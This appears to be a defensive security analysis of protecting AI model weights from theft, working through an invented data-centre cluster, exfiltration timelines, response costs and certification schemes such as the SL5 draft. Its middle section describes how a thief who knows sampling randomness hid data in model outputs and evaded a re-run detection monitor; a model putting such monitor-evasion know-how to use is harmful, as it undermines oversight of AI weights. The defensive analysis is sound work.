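| Network theft | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Outsiders take the drives | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| The same, with fence and door sensors disabled | 0.50 | 0.50 |
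| Custodian carries out a copy | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Cluster (lowest path)** | **0.30** | **0.03** |

The owner cannot know in advance which column applies.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the full-size file, with no second person watching the custodian, and changes one thing in each row.

| Change | Effect on its own path | Cluster's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.30 |
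| A second person watches every copy | Custodian: 0.30 to 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Daily chance of detection rises to 10 percent | Network: 0.61 to above 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Guards respond in 290 seconds | Disabled sensors: 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Daily chance of detection falls to 0.1 percent | Network: 0.61 to 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Cap rises to 100 megabits per second | Network: 0.61 to 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Thief shrinks the file to 1/32 | Network: 0.61 to 0.03 | 0.03 |
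| Guards respond in 500 seconds | Disabled sensors: 0.50 to 0 | 0 |

Only the second person raises the cluster's score, because the custodian's path scores lowest, and much better network detection and faster guards make no difference until the owner has dealt with the custodian. The second person raises the score only to 0.50, where the break-in with disabled sensors becomes the weakest path. Slower guards can ruin the score by themselves. If they take 500 seconds to respond, the alarm at the inner wall comes 20 seconds too late, and the thieves who disabled the outer sensors always get away.

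On the network path, as long as the probability of interruption is small, it is roughly the daily chance of detection times the number of days the transfer takes. A larger file or a lower cap means more days, so raising the cap tenfold reduces the probability as much as cutting the daily chance tenfold. The owner sets the cap and can try to measure the daily chance, but has to guess how far a thief can shrink the file. That guess matters most because it could be wrong by a factor of 32.

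Leaving out a path can do more harm than getting an input wrong. IAPS lists three ways for weights to leave a data centre electronically: the main network, the separate network administrators use to manage the machines, and covert channels. If the owner capped the main network but left a management link running at 1 gigabit per second, an attacker could copy out the full model over that link in 22 hours, and the cluster's score would be about 0.01.

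### Noticing a theft on the first day

A 55 percent daily chance of detection is far above anything in the breach records, but a monitor that re-runs the model's answers might reach it. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, compared answers with re-runs on a trusted server, as Rinberg and colleagues had done, and combined weak evidence from many answers. Their monitor's score starts at 1, rises when an answer differs from its re-run by more than rounding errors usually explain, and can fall after an ordinary answer. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs, is at most 1 percent, provided that ordinary traffic stays like the traffic used to calibrate it.

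The tests covered four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. A thief who did not know the random numbers used to generate each answer set off the alarm in every simulated run, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. One who knew them could hide data only where two tokens were almost equally likely. On one model with 30 billion parameters, this thief hid 0.03 bits per token and went undetected for all 250 answers in the test.

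At that rate, if the invented cluster sent out only checked answers, its connection could carry about 54 billion tokens a day, and the thief would need about four years to take even the shrunken file. Over that time, a 1 percent daily chance of noticing the intruder in some other way would give a probability of interruption above 0.99. The thief might be able to send more than 0.03 bits undetected, since Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried nothing higher with this attack on that model, but at four times the rate the theft would still take a year. Logs, software requests and staff email cannot be checked by a re-run, however, so they would need a separate connection with a much lower cap.

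### What the defenders do, and what a false alarm costs

The response at a cluster can be to hold people at the exit, but sending guards to the building does not stop a file transfer. That can require cutting the connection, revoking keys or powering down the machines.

| Response | Whom it stops | Time after the alarm | Main cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the outside connection | Network thief | 11 minutes (assumed) | Customers lose service |
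| Revoke keys | Thief who still needs one | Usually seconds to a minute, sometimes much longer | Programs that need the key stop |
| Power down | Thief who controls the servers | 15 minutes (assumed) | About $50,000 or more |
| Hold people at the exit | Custodian or drive thieves | 1 minute (assumed) | About $1,000 of staff time (assumed) |

The 11 minutes include 10 for someone to check the alarm and 1 to disconnect. In that time a thief using the whole cap gets another 825 megabytes, less than 0.3 percent of the shrunken file. Training can continue while the connection is down, so disconnecting mainly interrupts service to customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for that quarter, or about $7.7 million an hour. A company of that size would lose at most this much by cutting off every customer, since many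 pay by the month and others would come back later. The invented cluster serves only a few customers and would lose far less.

Investigating before cutting the connection makes interruption less likely. With a shrunken file and a 55 percent daily chance of detection, a 12-hour investigation would lower the probability of interruption from 0.90 to 0.85. Cutting first and investigating afterwards avoids this, but every false alarm then cuts the connection too, and there could be many. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how their test should combine suspicious tokens over time, so for comparison Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. That alarm went off in at least 98 percent of runs of 250 ordinary answers, too often for an owner to cut connections automatically, and it missed the thief who did not know the random numbers.

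A key can keep working after it is revoked. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*, a disabled encryption key usually works for up to another minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours. For customers who cannot wait, Google advises removing the user's permission to use the key, which takes effect within seconds. According to AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*, changes to keys typically take effect within a few seconds but sometimes take several minutes. Other kinds of key can be slower. Daily Security Review's *Deleted Google API Keys Stay Active for Up to 23 Minutes* describes tests by Joe Leon of Aikido Security on an older type of key that programs use to identify themselves to Google.

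With the cap in place, a thief can take 1.7 gigabytes in those 23 minutes. Without it, at Schwartau's 100 megabytes per second, the thief can take 138 gigabytes, or 44 percent of the shrunken file. Revoking an encryption key on a false alarm is easy to undo, because Google's customers can use a re-enabled key immediately. But revocation does not stop a thief who already controls a running server, where the weights are in readable form.

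That thief may also control the equipment that cuts the connection, or may have a route out that the defenders don't know about. Powering down the cluster addresses both problems. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* reports that a test cluster cut its power use by about 30 percent within 40 seconds in an emergency drill. This suggests that a controlled reduction can start quickly, although the drill only slowed some jobs. The example allows 10 minutes to check the alarm and 5 to shut down the cluster.

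Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a 1-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or almost $1 million an hour for the whole site. Electricity makes up only about 7 percent of that by Epoch's inputs, so idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones. At that rate, the invented cluster would cost about $145,000 an hour. If staff need 10 minutes to find that the alarm was false and another 10 to restart, the company loses about $48,000, plus any work done since the last checkpoint.

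Ten minutes for the restart is probably too optimistic. The figure comes from Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), who measured in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* how long training takes to resume after a fault when the other machines stay on. Connecting 98,000 chips takes about 200 seconds, and the first training step can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. Machines that have lost power must also boot. Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a cluster of this size has a fault every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, so one more restart would hardly stand out. Their new method cuts the stall to 3 minutes by restarting only the group of machines with the fault while the rest keep training. Defenders might isolate the machines the thief controls with a similarly short stall, but only if they identify those machines correctly.

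A sudden shutdown may also damage equipment. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that rapid swings in power have worn out batteries within months or even weeks, and that estimates of revenue lost to downtime range from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute. Malik also reports that Microsoft requires 99.999 percent reliability from one planned campus in Texas, which allows about 5 minutes of outage a year. If an owner had promised customers the same reliability, one 20-minute shutdown over a false alarm would use up almost four years' allowance.

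Shutting down many clusters at once can disturb the power grid beyond the site. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) describes a power line fault on 22 July 2026 that made numerous data centres in Northern Virginia switch to backup supplies. About 3,000 megawatts of demand left the grid at once, and the frequency jumped across the eastern United States grid before control systems brought it back. The invented cluster uses a twentieth of that power, but 20 such clusters could cause a similar jump if they ran the same software and their operators had orders to power down when someone published a serious flaw in it.

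Holding people at the exit is the cheapest response. Keeping 20 people for half an hour at an assumed $100 an hour each costs $1,000. Guards must also be able to hold people during a fire alarm, since a custodian could set one off and leave through an emergency exit without a search. The protective measures in Sandia's course include evacuation corrals, where guards can keep people together until they search them.

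### Getting every path to 0.9

In one Sandia exercise, students must propose upgrades that raise the probability of interruption to at least 0.9 for each group of insiders. The cluster's owner could reach 0.9 on all four paths with three changes, even if the thief has shrunk the file.

| Step | Path it changes | Cluster's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.03 |
| Lower the cap to 1 megabit per second and raise the daily chance of detection to 7.6 percent | Network: 0.03 to 0.90 | 0.30 |
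| Require a second person and improve the exit search from 0.3 to 0.7 | Custodian: 0.30 to 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Send guards to block the way out | Disabled sensors: 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.90 |

Lowering the cap to a tenth stretches the theft to 29 days, so the owner no longer needs the 55 percent. The connection can still carry about 5 billion tokens a day, enough for staff and a few customers.

The last step is to change when the theft counts as complete. The earlier example ended the timeline when the thieves had pulled out the drives, a cautious rule that gives the guards no credit for catching them on the way out. If the thieves need another 60 seconds to carry the drives off the site, an alarm from the cage's sensor leaves the guards 360 seconds, which is 40 more than they need. The thieves then get away only if they slip past both the wall's sensor and the cage's. But the guards have to know which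 way the thieves will leave, which the police at the Louvre did not, and catching them on the way out would be too late if they had already transmitted the weights by radio from inside the fence.

The owner can check the 7.6 percent by staging thefts. If a tester runs 20 realistic one-day thefts and staff notice at least 5, the owner can be 95 percent confident that the true daily chance of detection is above 7.6 percent. Four detections would not be enough to reach that confidence.

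## Whether a timeline could be certified

The owner of the invented cluster now has a score of 0.90 and the test results behind it. Customers, insurers and regulators would have to take both on trust unless an outside body checked and certified them. Several bodies already license, accredit or grade security, but they check different things.

### What existing schemes check

| Scheme | Attacker | Times it sets | Who decides |
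|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plant licence | Official design basis threat | None in public | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| US room for classified intelligence | Threats judged site by site | Guards respond within 5 or 15 minutes | Government accrediting official |
| Common Criteria certificate for a product | Four grades of attacker | Bands for the attacker's total effort, from a day to over six months | National certification body |
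| RAND security level | Five described attackers | None | No official assessor |

A nuclear licence comes closest to certifying a timeline, because it combines an officially defined attacker, an analysis of the site and live exercises. US rules require a plant to be able at all times to detect, assess, intercept and defeat attackers up to that official definition, called the design basis threat. The operator writes a security plan, the NRC approves it, and inspectors test it in mock attacks. The operator needs the NRC's permission before making a change that weakens the plan. But the licence includes no probability of interruption, and the NRC keeps the details of the attacker and the exercises secret, so outsiders learn only that the regulator was satisfied.

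The US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, often called ICD 705 after the main directive, limit how long guards may take to respond to an alarm. The limit is 5 minutes if staff leave material out (open storage) and 15 minutes if they lock it in GSA-approved containers (closed storage). The rules presumably allow the extra 10 minutes because a container delays thieves, but it may not delay them that long.

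In the earlier drive theft, the thieves need 550 seconds from the first cut in the fence. A Class 5 cabinet adds 300 seconds if two people attack it, which brings the total to 850. Guards who took the full 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, would arrive 50 seconds too late even if the fence sensor detected the first cut. The site could therefore meet the 15-minute limit and still have a probability of interruption of zero. With a 5-minute response and no cabinet, the probability would be 0.975. The longer limit makes more sense for plans or codes that the owner can change after a theft.

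Common Criteria is an international standard under which licensed laboratories test products such as smart cards and firewalls. The laboratory scores each attack by the time it takes, the attackers' expertise, their knowledge of the product, their access to it and their equipment. An attack that takes a day or less gets 0 points for time, one that takes three weeks gets 4, and one that takes more than six months gets 19. An attack that requires an expert gets 6 points for expertise, and one that an amateur could carry out gets 0. A higher total means the product resists stronger attackers.

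If an expert breaks a product in three weeks with public information and ordinary equipment, the total is 10, just enough for the product to count as resisting the weakest grade of attacker. If an amateur with an AI agent can later do the same in a day, the total falls to 0 and the product no longer counts as resisting any grade of attacker.

The laboratory's three weeks include the search for the flaw, which attackers can do at home, so the figure is not a delay in the timeline's sense. Smart-card evaluators score finding an attack separately from repeating it, and the score for repeating it is closer to a measure of delay.

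RAND describes its attackers in more detail than the other schemes do but sets no times. In its later report on algorithmic insights, RAND calls the matching scale descriptive rather than prescriptive. Two assessors could therefore put the same company at different levels without either making a measurement error.

### The SL5 draft

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an attempt to turn RAND's top security level into requirements. Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a co-author listed only as Guy wrote it for the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. About 100 people from AI companies, government and data centre firms take part in the task force's technical work. The acknowledgements name security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

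The text is a preliminary version 0.1, dated March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the machines that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave stays in one facility and runs only software that staff have tested and signed. Researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. Experiments, including those that AI models design and run, take place elsewhere on the isolated network.

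A hardware cap limits what can leave an enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to hold even if nobody detects the theft. They want the cap low enough to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", but they give no figure and list the threshold among their open questions.

The size of the model suggests a figure for the cap. For a 10-terabyte model to take a year to copy, the cap has to be about 2.5 megabits per second. If the thief can shrink the file to 1/32 of its size, the cap has to be about 79 kilobits per second, which carries some 430 million tokens of uncompressed text a day. That is enough for 1,000 researchers to have 430,000 tokens each, but far too little for a popular public service. If several enclaves hold copies, the cap has to cover their combined traffic, as with several data centres.

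Anything too large for the cap has to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. A certificate would have to treat those drives as a separate path.

Two authorised people have to be in the protected area at all times. Only holders of the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and when two people authorise an operation on the weights, at least one must hold that clearance. Interlocking doors at every entrance stop anyone from following a colleague in. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against state attackers, and leave open whether the government would have to help.

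Few of the requirements are stated as times.

| Requirement | Time in the draft | Use in a timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Guards respond, open storage | 5 minutes | Response |
| Guards respond, closed storage | 15 minutes | Response |
| Staff go through vetting again | Every 13 months (highest clearance) to 18 months (lowest) | None |
| Weights pass through the cap | No figure | Delay |
| Staff test whether data can get out | Interval left to the company | Evidence on delay and detection |

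Thiergart and colleagues took the two response limits from ICD 705. A cluster too large for rated cabinets would presumably count as open storage, so its guards would have 5 minutes to respond. The draft is more exact elsewhere. For example, it requires shielded racks to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. A laboratory can test a rack against that figure today, but nobody can test against the cap until the company chooses a number for it.

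The draft also moves accreditation of a site from a government official, as under ICD 705, to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It is hard to see how it could give a customer that assurance, since the officer who signs would also be held responsible for any failure.

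### Where AI companies stand

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, a level at which a company can probably stop professional criminals but not a state. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report.

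Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had done them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. If so, the reviewers cannot have timed a response or tested a barrier, and their ratings are judgements made from outside the company.

Anthropic's own account is not much more favourable. In its August risk report, Anthropic called sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no developer of the most advanced models meets the bar of defending against them. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with a senior researcher's access, so a company that does not plan for sophisticated insiders could fall slightly short of it, although RAND and Anthropic may not mean the same thing by an insider.

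Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen's proposed remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting staff access. These measures are close to those in the SL5 draft and could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies should have to do a lot more.

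For now, the US government relies on companies' promises. On 3 December 2026, its AI task force and six companies agreed on dates for a voluntary accord they had signed in September. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each have until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, and a company that misses the date faces no penalty. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026) adds that minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. A plan for technical controls, including cybersecurity, is due by the end of 2026.

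Companies will therefore hire auditors about a month before the minimum standards are due. It is also unclear how far the auditors will look into the theft of weights. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes their job in those words, and "model safety" could cover a model's behaviour but not the security of the building it runs in.

### What a timeline certificate would say

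An auditor who wanted to certify a timeline could fill in a form like this one. The entries are for the invented cluster after its upgrades, and the test results and dates are invented too.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What it protects | The only copy of one 10-terabyte model |
| Attackers | A thief who controls every server and can shrink the file to 1/32; two outsiders who know the plans and have disabled the fence and door sensors; one custodian without an accomplice |
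| Paths covered | The capped connection; the inner wall and cage; a drive carried out through the exit |
| Paths not covered | Transmitters hidden in delivered equipment; two custodians working together |
| Delay | 29 days to copy the shrunken file through the cap (March 2027); 240 seconds to break into a sample cage (January 2027) |
| Detection | Staff noticed 5 of 20 staged one-day thefts (February 2027) |
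| Response | Guards arrived within 320 seconds in 28 unannounced drills out of 28 (January to March 2027) |
| Lowest score | 0.90, for the network theft |
| Expiry | January 2028, or earlier if a listed change occurs |

The lowest score should appear with the other entries, because a reader who sees only 0.90 cannot know that it assumes an honest second custodian. The list of paths not covered may be the most useful line for a customer, but a company that pays for the certificate will want to keep that list short.

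Several of the figures come from small samples. If the auditor states three of them with 95 percent confidence each, the chance that at least one is too optimistic can be as high as 15 percent. To be 95 percent sure of all three at once, the auditor would have to state each with about 98 percent confidence, which requires more tests or lower figures.

The list of changes that void the certificate has to go beyond security equipment. If the company replaces the model with one half its size, the theft takes 14.5 days instead of 29, and the probability of interruption on the network path falls from 0.90 to 0.68, even though the locks and sensors are the same. Other changes that would void the certificate are a second copy of the weights in another building, a higher cap, a new management connection, a cut in the number of guards, or a tool that opens the sample cage in less than 240 seconds.

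Broken encryption belongs on the list for any site that moves weights on encrypted drives. Faisal reports that the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems from undisclosed discoveries at AI companies, and said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. A thief could likewise keep a stolen drive until its encryption can be broken, so a later advance could void a certificate after the theft.

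### The case against a certificate

No analyst can list every path an attacker might take. In 2011 a US National Academies committee advising on security at the sites that make and store nuclear weapons opposed attempts to make security risk assessments more quantitative or precise. Its main reason was that nobody has a comprehensive basis for working out which strategies a creative attacker might use or how probable each is.

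A timeline avoids part of this criticism. It assumes an attack and compares when the attacker and the defender would finish, so the analyst does not have to estimate how likely an attack is. But the analyst still has to think of the attacker's strategies. The certificate's score is the lowest among the listed paths, so a forgotten path, such as the invented cluster's management link, can only make the true figure lower. No diagram of fences and doors would have shown the alarms that were dismissed at Y-12 a year after the committee's report.

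Thiergart and colleagues require walls, floor and ceiling to form one continuous barrier. If every outgoing cable also passes through one capped device, all outside thieves, including those whose plans nobody foresaw, have to cross the barrier or use a cable. The analyst can then look for the weakest spot in this closed boundary instead of listing every route to it. Insiders are still a problem because they have permission to cross the boundary.

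No auditor can hire a team that matches the attackers who matter most, because RAND's SL5 attacker is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The NRC partly addresses this problem by having special-operations advisers help plan its exercises. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments with AI companies, which would at least let testers imitate methods that the government has seen. But such knowledge does not guarantee protection. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), US officials suspect hackers tied to China of getting into several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI.

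Software also changes too fast for a yearly certificate. A company may install dozens of updates in a day, and any of them could open or close a way in. A certificate voided by every update would rarely be valid, but if updates were ignored, the measured times would soon be out of date. Common Criteria certificates avoid this by covering one version of a product, but an evaluation may take months, and an owner who held back security updates to keep the certificate would be less safe.

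Publishing the times could help an attacker, because a thief who saw "320 seconds" on a certificate would know how long they had. Sandia's analysts assume that the attacker already knows every time, so publication doesn't change their calculations. But real thieves often have to guess, and some give up because they can't guess.

Publishing some figures does more harm than publishing others. A thief who learns that the cap is 1 megabit per second still needs 29 days, but one who learns the guards' response time can choose a faster tool or bring a third person. An owner could therefore publish the size of the model and the cap, and show the guards' response times only to the auditor. Customers would then have to trust the auditor about the physical paths, as the public trusts the NRC about nuclear plants, but the company would choose and pay the auditor.

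### Certifying only what a tester can time

Most of these objections concern software, human judgement and strategies nobody has thought of. Advocates of a certificate can reply that it should leave those out and credit only data caps, rated barriers, time locks and drilled responses. Passwords, firewalls and suspicious colleagues would count as zero, as in Schwartau's rule. Daily software updates would not affect the certificate as long as no software could change the cap, the locks or the alarms.

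There is good reason to give passwords and software no credit for delay. CyberScoop, a security news site, describes an intrusion in which attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in roughly three hours.

On the invented cluster, the strict rule changes the calculation for each kind of thief.

| Thief | Delay that counts | What the owner has to show |
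|---|---|---|
| Network thief who can shrink the file to 1/32 | 1 year, with the cap at 79 kilobits per second | The model will be worth little after a year, or someone will notice the theft before then |
| Two outsiders | 300 seconds for a Class 5 cabinet | Guards arrive in less than 300 seconds of an alarm at the cabinet |
| One custodian | 30 hours for a time lock on copying | Someone checks every copying request within 30 hours |

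In the outsiders' row, the rule means that the inner wall and the cage no longer count unless a laboratory has tested them, and neither do the 60 seconds for removing the drives. The guards' 320-second response, which gave 0.95 on the broken-in path before, is now 20 seconds too slow. Even a response at the SL5 draft's 5-minute limit would leave no margin. A vault door with the same rating and its own alarm would double the delay to 600 seconds. Three thieves who could share the work would need 400 seconds, which would still leave the guards a margin of 80 seconds.

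Against a thief who copies the model over the network, the strict rule depends almost entirely on the cap. If copying takes longer than the model stays valuable, the owner does not have to prove that anyone would notice, and the low detection rates in breach records no longer matter. But a cap that low would prevent the owner from serving most customers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within it, such as sending out only a plan that weaker models carry out. A certificate on these terms would suit a research cluster or an isolated site much better than the servers behind a public chatbot. The owner would also have to predict how long the model will stay valuable and how far a thief can compress it, and a tester cannot establish either one by timing an attack.

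On the physical paths, the strict certificate also depends on an alarm to mark when the response time begins. Unannounced drills can measure how quickly guards respond, but they cannot include an attack that trips no sensor. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key and used it on models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The way in had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it had led to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. On any day of those weeks, an auditor could have correctly certified a 90-minute response while Anthropic was unaware of the problem.
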